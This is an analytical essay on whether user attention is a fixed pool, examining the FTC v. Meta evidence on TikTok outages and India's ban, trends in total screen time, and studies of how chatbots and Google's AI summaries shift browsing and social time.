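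The FTC used cars to illustrate another weakness of short outages. People whose cars are in the garage for a day may take the bus, but this doesn't mean they would give up their cars for the bus if cars became slightly more expensive. A short outage also doesn't give people enough time to rebuild a network of friends on Snapchat. The FTC also pointed out that Meta's studies gave conflicting results. Chrome gained less than half as much time as TikTok in the outage study, but more than twice as much as TikTok in the payment experiment on Facebook.

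TikTok went offline in January 2025 as a US ban was about to take effect. This is the most recent of the four events and the only one for which anyone has given rough shares of the diverted time. The court found that the largest share of the freed time went to Facebook, followed by Instagram and then YouTube. *FTC v. Meta*, The Verge's coverage of the trial, reports that Meta's lead lawyer put Facebook's share of the diverted use at 20% and Instagram's at 17%. If the ranking and the shares come from the same analysis, YouTube received at most 17%, and the three apps together received between 37% and 54%.

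These may be shares of only the time that went to other apps, as in the 2021 study, and not of all the time TikTok lost. If so, the true range is lower. It would be between 23% and 33% for the three apps if people spent 39% of the lost time off their phones, as in the payment experiment on Facebook. Either way, much of the time went outside the three largest alternatives.

The shares also seem inconsistent with the percentage gains. Instagram's use rose about six times as much as Facebook's in percentage terms, yet Facebook supposedly received more of the diverted use. Both can be true only if Americans normally spend about seven times as much time on Facebook as on Instagram, which is hard to believe. The figures more likely come from different measurements or cover different groups of people, so the range above is only a rough estimate.

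YouTube's analysts studied the same shutdown by looking at people who tried to open TikTok, found it down and opened another app within five minutes. These people spent the most time on Facebook, then Instagram. The finding helps rank the alternatives, and it is evidence against the FTC's view that TikTok is an entertainment app like YouTube and unlike Facebook. But the method excludes anyone who didn't open another app within those five minutes. People who try to open TikTok during an outage are also already on their phones and looking for something to do, so an outage of a few hours probably exaggerates how much time would go to other apps if TikTok closed for good. Some of the increase may also have come from people opening Instagram to find out what had happened to TikTok.

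### India's ban

India's ban lasted long enough for people to form new habits. It removed about 200 million users from TikTok, according to Lauren Feiner, who covered the trial for The Verge. Teenagers reacted especially strongly. The number using Facebook each day rose by 12%, and the average teenage user spent 27% more time there, which implies that teenagers' total time on Facebook rose by about 42%.

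John List, Meta's expert, used a synthetic control to estimate how much of the growth in India was due to the ban. A synthetic control is a weighted average of places where the event did not happen. The weights are chosen so that the average closely matches the affected place before the event. The gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect.

Two weeks after the ban, time on Facebook had risen by more than 20% in India and fallen in the control. After nine months, it was up more than 60% in India and unchanged in the control. Time on Instagram had risen by 150% in India but only about 25% in the control, so Indians were spending about twice as much time there as they would have if it had grown as it did in the control (2.5 ÷ 1.25 = 2).

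The pandemic is an alternative explanation, since Indians were stuck at home in 2020. The court did not discuss it, but a synthetic control partly accounts for it because people in the comparison countries were living through the pandemic too. The pandemic would bias the comparison only if lockdowns changed phone use differently in India than in those countries. That is possible, but the difference would have to be large to explain a gap of 60%.

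Reels is a more serious complication for the Instagram figure. Meta launched Reels, a close copy of TikTok, on Instagram in India in July 2020, within about two weeks of the ban, which the ruling also leaves out. Some of Instagram's growth may therefore have come from Reels, which might have attracted people even if TikTok had stayed. Reels cannot explain much of Facebook's growth, because Facebook did not add it until 2021. The Facebook result is therefore more convincing evidence that people moved because of the ban.

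India banned dozens of other Chinese apps on the same day, including other short-video apps, so some of the time that moved to Meta may have come from those apps rather than from TikTok. This makes the ban a larger shock than the loss of TikTok alone, but it matters little to whether feeds compete with one another.

The gains grew over time, with Facebook's lead over the control roughly tripling. That lead should have shrunk if the ban had only created a brief gap in people's routines, because they would have found other things to do. The growth fits Aridor's expectation about extended shutdowns. It also means short outages may understate switching in one respect, even if they exaggerate it by catching people with their phones in hand. But the ruling does not report how many minutes Indians had spent on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, so we cannot tell what share of TikTok's lost time Meta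 gained.

### TikTok's arrival

TikTok entered the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly users there by 2025. Meta estimated in 2021 that TikTok was reducing active users' time on Facebook by 4% to 7% and on Instagram by 4% to 5%. These averages included many people who had never installed TikTok. Among Facebook users who had, the estimated reduction was 17% to 26%. The two Facebook estimates are consistent if about a quarter of Facebook's users had adopted TikTok. But people who installed TikTok may already have been losing interest in Facebook, so the accuracy of the larger estimate depends on how well Meta separated TikTok's effect from other causes.

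The court thought that by 2025 the average effect was probably closer to the higher range, because the number of Americans using TikTok had grown by about 80%. But if the effect per user stayed the same, that growth would turn an average reduction of 4% to 7% into roughly 7% to 13%, which is still nearer to the lower range. The average would reach the higher range only if TikTok's users had also become much more absorbed in it. Meanwhile, Reels had probably brought some time back to Meta.

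The 17% to 26% reduction is a share of the time adopters had spent on Facebook, so estimating how much of TikTok's time came from Facebook requires usage figures for both apps. An internal Meta document from 2019, cited by the FTC, put average use at 53 minutes a day for TikTok's daily users but gave no figure for Facebook. If a typical adopter had been spending 40 minutes a day on Facebook, the reduction would be 7 to 10 minutes, or about 13% to 20% of the 53 minutes spent on TikTok. If the adopter had been spending an hour a day on Facebook, the share would be about 19% to 29%. The share could be higher if adopters used TikTok less than its daily users did, but on these figures most of TikTok's time came from somewhere other than Facebook.

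The FTC and the court used that 2019 document to support opposite conclusions. The FTC said TikTok's rise had cut Instagram use by only 24 seconds a day. The court noted that TikTok accounted for almost a quarter of the time Instagram had lost over the previous year. Both descriptions are fair, but neither gives a diversion ratio. Dividing 24 seconds by the 53 minutes a day that TikTok users spent on the app gives less than 1%. That is far too low, because the 24 seconds are averaged over all of Instagram's daily users, whether or not they used TikTok. If Instagram had ten daily users for every one of TikTok's, it lost 4 minutes for every 53 minutes spent on TikTok, or about 8%.

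TikTok's effect was clearest among young adults, who cut their time on Meta's apps by 11% in eighteen months. The executive who took over Facebook in 2021 testified that falling use was Facebook's biggest challenge at the time and that TikTok was the main reason. Meta expected the new competitor to cost it $3 billion in advertising revenue. The FTC put the expected loss at $3 billion to $6 billion, but compared it with a forecast that Meta's annual revenue would grow from $82 billion in 2020 to about $150 billion in 2024. Meta's actual advertising revenue in 2024 was over $160 billion.

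The FTC also argued that time on both Facebook and Instagram grew throughout TikTok's rise. This is difficult to reconcile with the executive's testimony, unless the two sides were referring to different periods or groups of users. If the FTC is right, TikTok's time came mainly from other activities, or from time that new users and habits were adding to phone use anyway, rather than from a fall in use of Meta's apps. TikTok may still have taken many minutes that Meta would otherwise have gained.

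### The Cellophane argument

The FTC's argument that users leave a monopolist's product more readily goes back to a 1956 case about food wrapping. The US Supreme Court decided that the chemical company du Pont had no monopoly in cellophane because buyers could use other flexible packaging. Salop, Collard-Wexler, Ederer and colleagues (2026), six economists supporting the FTC's appeal, explain why this was a mistake in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal*. Cellophane cost two to seven times as much as the alternatives. A monopolist raises its price until a further increase would lose too many customers to be profitable, and at that price even poor substitutes look attractive. Economists use the term "Cellophane fallacy" for treating buyers' readiness to leave as proof of competition.

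In Meta's case, the main complaint was about ads. The ratio of ads to other posts in Facebook's mobile feed tripled between 2014 and 2022. People may have left for TikTok because Facebook had become so unpleasant, and might have stayed with a better Facebook even with TikTok available.

The court answered that this fallacy could not explain most of the evidence. When TikTok disappears, fewer people should move to a worse Facebook, so the fallacy would make the apps look like weaker substitutes than they are. An outage removes Meta's own apps altogether, whatever their quality. Ads also seemed too weak a deterrent to explain the movement to TikTok, because Facebook users who saw no ads spent only 7% more time on Facebook, whereas those who adopted TikTok spent 17% to 26% less.

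Salop and colleagues interpret the 7% differently. If removing every ad increases use so little, a company would lose money by showing fewer, which is consistent with an app already showing as many ads as a monopolist would. They combine this with the sharp fall in use in the payment experiment. But $4 an hour was a much stronger incentive than a few more ads, which by Goodman and colleagues' estimate would hardly reduce use. So there is little sign that ads had reached the level at which people start to leave in large numbers. The court's reply is convincing about ads but less complete about other complaints, such as poor privacy and too few posts from friends, because an ad experiment cannot measure their effects.

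The Cellophane problem matters less for the question of fixed attention than it does in court, because it mainly concerns how readily people leave an app, while a diversion ratio describes where they go. Those destinations could still change if a better Facebook kept a different mix of users, but there is no obvious reason this would turn a large flow to TikTok into a small one.

### Substitutes without a fixed total

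Under the legal test, a group of products is a market if a single owner of them all would profit by making them slightly worse than they would be under competition. If too many people would leave for something outside the group, the group is too narrow. The court acknowledged that none of the outages, bans or experiments measured this directly. It relied on the consistent pattern across them and on the billions that Meta had spent on Reels to keep up with TikTok. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), an advocacy group that wants the ruling thrown out, objects that the court gave decisive weight to the diversion studies.

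Salop and colleagues compare the studies to a power cut. During one, people may go to an air-conditioned cinema or light candles, but neither option limits what an electric company can charge. That is a reasonable objection to using outages to define a market, but outages can still show what people do with their time when the power fails or TikTok is down.

The court decided that Meta is not a monopolist now because TikTok and YouTube are close enough substitutes for Facebook and Instagram. It did not decide whether buying Instagram and WhatsApp had been illegal, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted in a December 2025 memorandum. It also did not find that the total time people spend on these apps is fixed. Neither side needed to prove that, because two feeds can be close substitutes even if people who use one less spend half of the freed time sleeping.

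Meta had a reason to play down time that went to neither its own apps nor its competitors'. When the payment experiment showed large gains for games and time off the phone, the company said that people had more time for things they liked, and that this was not substitution. The FTC replied that the same could be said of the gains for TikTok and YouTube. Whether or not the law counts it as substitution, an hour that moves from Facebook to a walk is not spent on any feed. To count such hours, we would need to know how much total screen time fell during each interruption, and the ruling doesn't give that figure for any of them.

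## Whether total time on screens is still growing

If new products only took time from older ones, people's total time on screens would stay level. Analytics firms, regulators and statistical agencies publish many totals for screen time, but few measure the same thing. Some add up hours across the whole world, so they rise when more people get phones. Others count an hour spent watching television while using a phone as two hours.

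### More hours or more people

People spent 108.0 billion more hours in social media apps in 2025 than in 2024, according to EMARKETER's *GenAI was 2025's fastest-rising app category*. Generative AI apps and assistants had the next-largest gain, at 30.3 billion hours.

The social media figure is less dramatic beside the total. 9to5Mac's *Sensor Tower’s State of Mobile 2026*, which summarizes the same research, puts all time in social apps at nearly 2.5 trillion hours, or more than 90 minutes a day for the average mobile user. The gain was therefore about 4.5%. Over roughly the same period, the number of social media accounts grew by 4.8%, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. Dividing one by the other gives the change in time per account:

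(1 + growth in hours) ÷ (1 + growth in accounts) − 1 = 1.045 ÷ 1.048 − 1 ≈ −0.3%

Time per account hardly changed, so most of the 108 billion hours can be attributed to new users. This estimate is rough because the account figures include some duplicates and fakes, and the two sources don't cover exactly the same apps. New users may also use the apps less, which would lower the average and could hide a small increase in scrolling among established users.

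Time spent on AI assistants is growing much faster, from a much smaller base. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) projected 36 billion hours on generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. People spend even more time on AI websites, about 23 billion hours in the first quarter of 2026 alone, up 41% from a year earlier. Visits rose only 28%, so the average visit got about 10% longer, reaching about 20 minutes, though chatbots left open in browser tabs may account for some of that.

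People spend about 41 billion hours a quarter on AI apps and websites, around 7% of the time they spend in social apps. Time spent in AI apps grew by 30.3 billion hours in 2025, or about one minute a day for the average mobile user. Even if all of that added time had come from social media, the loss would have been hard to see in the totals.

New users can't explain much growth in the United States, where 91% of Americans owned a smartphone in 2024, up from 35% in 2011, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Yet *Time Spent on Social Media Eclipses Entertainment*, a report by the analytics firm Apptopia on the first quarter of 2026, describes total mobile time as still growing. It gives no overall rate, but we can estimate one from its figures for entertainment apps. Time in those apps rose by about 32% in three years, while their share of all mobile time fell by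 nearly two percentage points. If the share fell from 33% to 31%, total time must have grown by about 40% (1.32 × 33 ÷ 31 = 1.41), and other plausible starting shares give almost the same answer.

Growth of 40% in three years is surprisingly large. Some of it is probably time that moved to phones from laptops and televisions, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that people spend a fixed amount of time on their phones.

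Apptopia also concludes that chatbots are taking time from web browsing, but time in browsers rose by 1.4% over the three years and by 8% in the last year, even as time on chatbots more than quadrupled. Browsers and chatbots, which Apptopia groups together, lost 3.3 points of share over the three years. Browsers lost share because other apps grew faster, though time in browsers might have grown more without chatbots.

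### The claim that social media has peaked

A *Financial Times* column, republished in The Irish Times as *Has social media finally peaked* (2025), argued that time on social media peaked in 2022 and has fallen since. The evidence came from surveys of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries by GWI, a company that studies media habits. Across the developed world, people aged 16 and over spent an average of 2 hours and 20 minutes a day on social platforms at the end of 2024, almost 10% (about 15 minutes) less than in 2022. Teenagers and people in their twenties cut back most. North America was the exception. Use there was still rising and was 15% higher than in Europe.

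GWI's *Time spent on media* explains that the company replaced the questions behind this series in the last quarter of 2024. The company now asks about the most recent day instead of an average day, and the top answer is "4+ hours", whereas the old answers went up to more than ten. Someone who scrolls for seven hours is now counted as spending four. Kemp (2025), who compiles widely used reports from GWI's data, warned that the new values are not comparable with the old ones.

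The column doesn't mention the change, and it is unclear whether its figures include the new answers. If they do, the cap alone could have produced the pattern the column reported, a fall that was largest among the heaviest users. But the column describes a smooth curve that turned down in 2022, two years before the new questions, and a change in the survey should have lowered the North American figures too. A real decline outside North America therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

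A different survey reverses both parts of the pattern. S&P Global (2025) found that American adults' average time on social media fell from 2.7 hours a day in early 2023 to 2.4 in the third quarter of 2025, while among Gen Z adults it rose from 4.5 hours to 5.1. Older Americans must therefore have cut back by more than the 18-minute average. This is hard to reconcile with Apptopia's figures, in which social apps gained share of a fast-growing total. People are poor at estimating their own usage, which is a reason to prefer phone records, but analytics firms also have to extrapolate from the phones they have data on. I would not put much weight on either source alone for the American trend.

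DataReportal responds to talk of the "death" of social media by pointing to the growth in accounts, but a platform can gain users while each one spends less time there. In GWI's newer data, time on social and video feeds was 18 hours and 36 minutes a week in mid-2025, but that total includes sites such as YouTube, so it can't be used to extend the column's series.

EMARKETER's *Worldwide time spent with media is declining for the first time* reports estimates by the research firm PQ Media for media of all kinds. The average consumer spent 57.2 hours a week with media in 2024, 11.1% more than in 2019, or about 49 extra minutes a day. PQ Media forecast a dip to 57 hours in 2025, a fall of less than two minutes a day and the first since the Great Recession. The earlier rise is much more informative than this small forecast dip, because it could not have happened if the total time people spend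 with media were fixed.

### What time diaries record

Official time-use surveys avoid totals that exceed 24 hours a day. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people in 2025 and asked each to go through the previous day from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. When someone had done two things at once, the interviewer recorded only the main one, so every day adds up to exactly 24 hours.

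Americans aged 15 and over averaged 9.0 hours of sleep (including naps and lying awake) and 5.2 hours of leisure, half of it watching television. Face-to-face socializing fell from 41 minutes a day in 2015 to 35 in 2025. Games and leisure computer use, a category that includes social media as well as board games, rose from 25 minutes to 37. Even if all six minutes lost from socializing had gone to games and computers, the other six would have had to come from somewhere else. And since the survey interviews different people each year, it can't show whether those who socialized less were the ones who spent more time on screens. (The 2025 figures also have a gap of six weeks in the autumn, when a government shutdown stopped the interviews.)

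The 37 minutes is far below the 2.4 hours of social media use in S&P Global's survey. Much of the difference is probably scrolling that people do while doing something else, such as eating or watching television, which a diary of main activities leaves out. Diaries are good evidence that television and sleep still take up much of the day, but they are a poor measure of phone use.

British figures come closer to a total for all screens. *Online Nations Report 2025* (2025), from the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, found that adults spent four and a half hours a day online on personal phones, tablets and computers in May 2025, ten minutes more than a year before. That figure excludes television sets. Ofcom's *Media Nations UK 2026* (2026) puts video viewing at home at 4 hours and 23 minutes a day in 2025, seven minutes less than in 2024, with 88% of it on TV sets in both years. Viewing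 on TV sets therefore fell by about six minutes, and the combined time on TV sets and the other devices rose from about 498 minutes a day to 501, an increase of less than 1%.

That sum is only a rough guide, because it mixes figures for adults with figures for everyone aged four and over and counts some minutes twice, but the total appears to have nearly stopped growing. Within home video, live and recorded television lost 14 minutes a day, while broadcasters' on-demand services and other streaming gained three minutes each, and sites such as YouTube and TikTok stayed at 51 minutes. About half of the time television lost therefore went to something other than watching video at home. Part of the fall was a return to normal, because the Olympics and the European football championship had raised viewing the previous year.

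### Two screens at once

In Britain, social media use peaks on Wednesdays at half past eight in the evening, and so does live television. Many people are presumably doing both, and most totals count those minutes twice. For somebody with two devices,

recorded time = time with at least one screen + time with both

Suppose a man watches television for two hours and scrolls on his phone for 45 minutes of that time. His recorded total is 165 minutes, though only 120 have passed. If he watches for two hours again the next evening but scrolls for an hour of it, the total rises to 180 minutes, and he has taken no time from sleep, friends or the television.

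The overlap is large. Nielsen (2025) put Americans' media time at ten hours a day in early 2024, across television, radio, phones, tablets and computers. The time diaries record only about five hours of leisure a day. Even if people filled every leisure minute with media, nearly half of the ten hours would have to overlap with other media or take place during work, travel, meals and chores. McKinsey's estimate for Britain, which Ofcom quotes, is also over ten hours a day.

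Oh Lam and Wallsten ran into the same problem in their records of household internet use. They assumed that each request to a website meant two minutes of use, so if a household opened a news site and a streaming site in the same two-minute window, each site got the full two minutes. Without a correction for multitasking, the total for a day online came to far more than 24 hours.

So a rising total can't refute a fixed pool of clock time with a screen, because people may only be using more screens at once. Some of the 49 extra minutes in PQ Media's estimate may be this kind of overlap. Advertisers gain from a second screen, but a company trying to hold somebody's full attention faces competition from it that usage statistics don't measure.

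### What Meta's panel can show

Changes in total screen time don't show how much time people move between apps. In the eighteen-week panel of nearly 50,000 phone users described earlier, YouTube gained the most time, followed by TikTok, when people spent less time on Facebook or Instagram.

Correlations like these can mislead in either direction. A student may spend more time on both Instagram and YouTube during a holiday, and less on both during exams. The two apps would then look like complements, even if each extra minute on one took half a minute from the other. Swings in free time tend to hide substitution in this way, which makes it more striking that YouTube still gained when Meta's apps lost. But suppose a viewer neglects Facebook to watch a long new series on a favourite YouTube channel. Time on Facebook would fall and time on YouTube would rise, although nothing about Facebook had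 driven the viewer away.

Oh Lam and Wallsten tried to get around this with an instrumental variable, an outside factor that changes time on one activity but affects the other only through that change. A good one is hard to find, and without it, panel data can suggest which apps compete but can't show how many minutes one takes from another. Eighteen weeks is also too short to show whether people's total use is growing over the years.

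### Radio, newspapers and television

Television raised the same questions in the 1950s. Hilde Himmelweit's 1958 study of British children, *Television and the Child*, found that television mainly replaced time spent on radio, comics and the cinema, which had met similar needs, and made bedtime only a little later. Radio survived because people could listen while doing other things. Just under nine in ten British adults still listen every week, according to Ofcom, and vehicles now account for 26% of listening hours, up from 21% in 2022. The share of adults who read a printed newspaper at least monthly fell from 41% in 2019 to 21% in 2026, but the share who read a printed book fell only slightly, to 52%.

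In 1972 the communication researcher Maxwell McCombs proposed a similar limit on money. Under his "relative constancy" hypothesis, Americans spend a roughly constant share of their income on mass media, so a new medium has to take its revenue from the old ones. Later researchers found that spending rose above the old share when households started paying for video recorders and cable. The hypothesis is of little use for free feeds in any case, since users give up time rather than money.

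### A limit for some ages and countries

This record fits badly with the idea that everyone has a fixed amount of screen time. Time with media grew for years before 2025, and overlap would have to have increased very substantially to account for all of that growth. It is more plausible that some groups have reached a level they are unlikely to go much beyond.

Young Britons are the group most likely to have stopped increasing their screen time. People aged 16 to 24 watched 3 hours and 8 minutes of video a day at home in 2025, eight minutes less than in 2022, and even their time on sites like YouTube and TikTok fell by six minutes. Ofcom thinks they are reaching saturation, with social media, games and other online entertainment competing for the same hours. The figures exclude viewing away from home, so their total screen time may still be growing. But a new product aimed at them probably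 has to take much of its time from other screen activities.

Older people are still increasing their viewing. Britons aged 75 and over watched 6 hours and 30 minutes of video a day at home, up 33 minutes since 2022, largely because they took up streaming while keeping most of their ordinary television. With more free time in retirement, they watch twice as much video at home as the youngest adults, so if there is a ceiling on screen time, it is evidently not set by the length of the day.

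In the United States, by contrast, S&P Global's survey shows young adults' social media time still rising and older people's falling. Neither its figures for young adults nor Apptopia's data on overall phone use show any sign of a limit. It is too early to say how much AI adds to American children's total screen time, because Common Sense Media (2026) included chatbots and companions in its survey of young people's media use for the first time this October, and there are no earlier figures for comparison.

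Worldwide screen time can keep rising for years in places where many people are still getting their first smartphone, even if existing owners spend no more time on theirs. A company can grow in those places without taking time from a rival feed. In Britain, where total screen time is almost level, a product that gains ten minutes a day across the population will probably reduce the time people spend on other screens, unless it reverses the recent trend and increases the total.

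## What chatbots and companions take time from

Much of the evidence about which activities lose time to chatbots comes from Comscore, an American company that gives households free software and other rewards for letting it record the websites they visit on their home computers. Three groups of researchers have used its records to study how people's browsing changes when they start using a chatbot.

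### Fewer searches and fewer small sites

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, followed 2,041 people who became regular chatbot users, mostly of ChatGPT, during its first year. People who take up a chatbot may differ from people who never do, so the researchers compared early adopters with later ones:

effect of adoption = change among people who have started − change over the same weeks among people who have yet to start

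Behaviour hardly changed for about 20 weeks. The table shows the average weekly differences after that. Page requests are the web addresses a browser loads, including some it loads in the background.

| Activity per person per week | Before adoption | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All searches | 32.7 | −7.1 |
| Searches phrased as questions | 3.8 | −1.3 |
| Page requests, 1,000 most popular sites | 3,220 | +470 (not significant) |
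| Page requests, all other sites | 1,105 | −488 |
| Page requests, education sites | 170 | −152 |
| Page requests, social media | 180 | +62 (not significant) |

Searches phrased as questions fell by a third, while searches for a particular site, such as typing "amazon" to get to Amazon, did not change significantly. We would expect this if people now ask the chatbot their questions instead. Sites outside the top 1,000 lost 44% of their traffic from these users.

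In their slides on these results, Padilla and colleagues report no effect on social media use, but their estimate is too imprecise to support that. Its 95% interval runs from 85 fewer page requests a week to 210 more, so adopters may have nearly halved their social media use or more than doubled it. The study does show that any drop was not large and consistent enough to stand out from the noise.

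The fall of almost 90% at education sites looks too large for chatbots alone to explain. For someone who started using ChatGPT in January or February, the twentieth week falls in June or July, when most students are on holiday. Comparing early with later adopters removes this seasonal drop only if both groups include about the same number of students, but students adopted ChatGPT early. The records end in October 2023, a year before ChatGPT offered live web search, so the effect on searches may well be larger now.

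### More leisure on the home computer

In *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Blank, Schubert and Zhang use Comscore records from more than 200,000 households between 2021 and 2024. They find that households that adopt ChatGPT spend a smaller share of their browsing time on search and news, and much more time on leisure sites.

People often start using a chatbot because something else in their lives has changed. Someone who loses a job may use ChatGPT to write cover letters and also play more games, without one causing the other. The economists therefore needed an instrumental variable for adoption, and built one from browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They used a language model to list five main activities for each of the 160,000 most visited sites and rate how many of them ChatGPT could help with. Wikipedia scored five out of five, Google three and Facebook zero. A household's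 exposure is the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites that scored four or five.

Exposed households had more to gain from ChatGPT, and more of them took it up. By the end of 2024, 20% of the most exposed third had used it on a home computer, against 12% of the least exposed third. The effect of adoption is then a ratio:

effect of adoption = effect of exposure on browsing ÷ effect of exposure on adoption

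For leisure sites, this is 0.029 ÷ 0.019, or about 1.5. The economists measured time in logarithms, so adoption multiplies leisure browsing by about 4.5. The true figure is probably much lower. The 95% interval runs from about 1.1 times to 18 times, and dividing by 0.019 multiplies any error in the 0.029 by more than 50. If a one-unit increase in log exposure would have raised leisure browsing by 1% even without ChatGPT, the method would wrongly attribute a further 70% increase to adoption.

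A difference of that size could easily exist. Many of the high-scoring sites are for schoolwork, and a child who did lessons online in 2021 may have been a teenager with a gaming computer by 2024. Some evidence does support the economists' finding. Leisure browsing showed no significant difference by exposure in the year before ChatGPT's release, and the gap opened mainly in 2024, when adoption rose sharply. They also compared households only with others of similar age and income in the same area. It is reasonable to accept that leisure browsing rose but disregard the estimate of how much.

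By their account, ChatGPT makes studying, job hunting and looking things up faster, and people spend the time they save on leisure. They calculate that it roughly doubles the efficiency of such tasks. But their best estimate is that time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, did not fall at all. If so, the extra leisure did not come out of that time. Total browsing rose too, so at least some of the extra minutes must have come from places the records don't cover, such as phones, television, chores or sleep. A family that moved its gaming from a phone to a computer would look just like one that had started to play more. (The estimate for productive time is also very imprecise, with an interval from a fall of 64% to a rise of about 180%, so a real saving may be hidden in it.)

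It is also unclear how much of the extra leisure went to feeds. Games' share of browsing time rose by 10 percentage points, while social media's rose by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points (interval -5.5 to +8.3). Blank and colleagues count YouTube as a mixed-use site rather than a leisure site, and time on mixed-use sites did not change significantly.

Their most detailed records show that in the half hours when people used ChatGPT, an average of 80% of their browsing was on productive sites and 8% on leisure sites. In those periods, they spent less time on Facebook and YouTube than similar people who never used ChatGPT. People evidently consult an assistant mostly while doing something like homework, when they would be less likely to scroll anyway. This limits how much time an assistant can take directly from a feed. ChatGPT's small size also limited this, since it accounted for only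 0.4% of all browsing time on these computers at the end of 2024.

### More websites, or fewer clicks

In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) also used Comscore data but found that people visit more websites after adopting a chatbot. Among 4,394 people who adopted one between August 2023 and January 2024, the number of different sites visited each week rose at once and was still higher weeks later, while searches jumped and then declined.

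This seems to contradict what Padilla and colleagues found, but both results can be true. Gholami and colleagues counted the number of different sites people visited, while Padilla and colleagues counted page requests. Someone who goes from viewing five pages on each of six sites to one page on each of ten small sites visits more sites but requests fewer pages. Gholami and colleagues also followed people for only 12 weeks after adoption, and the falls in the other study appeared only after about 20 weeks.

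The chatbot may not have caused the increase, because people may start using one when they have a complicated task, such as planning a holiday, that would have sent them to many sites anyway. Gholami and colleagues make this point and warn against treating the result as causal. Their second sample, 308 people whose browsing they recorded in 2025, fits this explanation. Sessions with both a search engine and a chatbot covered about 21 sites on average, compared with 17 for search alone and about 6 for a chatbot alone.

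Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that often appear above its search results, are easier to study because a researcher can remove them without the user noticing. For a January 2026 experiment described in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension deleted the summaries for 374 of them, chosen at random, and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It changed nothing for another 396. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

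Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked through to other websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times when the extension had removed it, a reduction of 38%. These searches ended without any such click 72% of the time with the summary and 54% of the time without it. Almost all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page. Across all searches, including those without a summary, other websites lost about one visit per ten searches.

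People searched just as often with the summaries as without them. Agarwal and Sen found no detectable change in clicks on ads, though their experiment could have missed a small one. So Google apparently lost neither searches nor ad clicks, even though websites lost visitors. People were also equally satisfied with their searches with or without the summaries, which makes it doubtful that the summaries saved them much effort. In a third group, the extension sent every search to Google's conversational AI Mode. Many of these people uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so at least some users did not want a chatbot in place of a search engine.

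In their 2025 sample, Gholami and colleagues found that people visited an average of 17 sites in search sessions with an AI summary and 12 in sessions without one. They suggest that people may spend the time a summary saves on other sites. But Google also tends to show summaries for complex questions, which lead to more browsing in any case. The experiment avoided this problem by randomizing who saw the summaries, so it is much better evidence about clicks, but it does not establish what people did with any time they saved.

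### An assistant that helps the feed

If an assistant saves people time and they spend some of it scrolling, the assistant and the feed are complements. Suppose a man needs 20 minutes a day to look things up with a search engine but only 5 with an assistant, and he spends 5 of the 15 minutes saved on a feed and 10 asleep. If the assistant then goes offline for good and he returns to his old habits, the diversion ratios from the assistant are 400% to search, −100% to the feed and −200% to sleep.

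| Activity | Change in minutes | Diversion ratio from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | +20 | 400% |
| Feed | −5 | −100% |
| Sleep | −10 | −200% |
| Total | +5 | 100% |

The ratio for the feed is negative because the feed loses a minute of use for every minute the assistant loses. The feed's owner therefore gains when the assistant attracts more use. The extra minutes the man spent on both products came from searching, but an observer who saw only those two increases might conclude that his screen time had no limit.

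An AI assistant frees up time for feeds only if it finishes tasks quickly. If a task would take someone 20 minutes without the assistant, a 20-minute conversation saves no time, and a 30-minute one may take some of the extra time from the feed. An AI companion has no task to finish, so it is much more likely to compete with feeds. Chatbots as a group may therefore have no single relationship with feeds, and the same product could be a complement for someone who asks it about tax and a substitute for someone who chats with it in bed.

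There is little evidence so far that assistants increase the use of social media feeds. The two Comscore studies that report estimates for social media both find positive ones, as the idea predicts, but neither estimate differs significantly from zero.

### Two weeks without an assistant

If an assistant frees time, giving it up should leave people with less time for other things. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Between May and July 2026, they paid American ChatGPT users to stay off AI assistants for either fourteen days (306 people) or one day (319 people). Participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84% used it most often for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites in Chrome and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

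The table gives the average differences between the fourteen-day group and the one-day group, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Social interactions each day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socializing each day | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | 0.576 |

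People who gave up AI felt a little less lonely and saw others more often. The paper's summary says they also spent significantly more time socializing, but the average difference over the two weeks was not statistically significant. The gap widened by 0.024 standard deviations a day, a statistically significant trend. If it grew in a straight line, the groups started almost equal and ended about 0.3 standard deviations apart.

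These results seem to conflict with the idea that assistants free a lot of time. People who gave them up did not work detectably longer, and they seem to have had more time for other people. When the researchers asked how their social lives had changed, 8% of people in the fourteen-day group said they had turned to friends, family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Another 9% said they had more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices, but 42% reported little or no change. Some people may also have put off tasks or done them less well, which a measure of working hours would miss.

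Zhao and colleagues argue that an assistant can replace human contact even when nobody uses it for company. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe no longer phones a parent to get it, and so misses the conversation that would have followed. Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, which is consistent with a gradual change of habits. It did not fall more among those who used it for more minutes a day, as it should have if the main problem were that chatbots fill hours people would otherwise spend with friends.

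The loneliness result is fairly fragile. The researchers chose the sample size to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations or more, three times what they found. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey of the two-week period, compared with 86% of the other group, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. The outcomes were also self-reported, and people who knew they had given up AI may have expected to see more of their friends. But the researchers had registered loneliness as a main outcome in advance, and there was still a difference of 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after the experiment.

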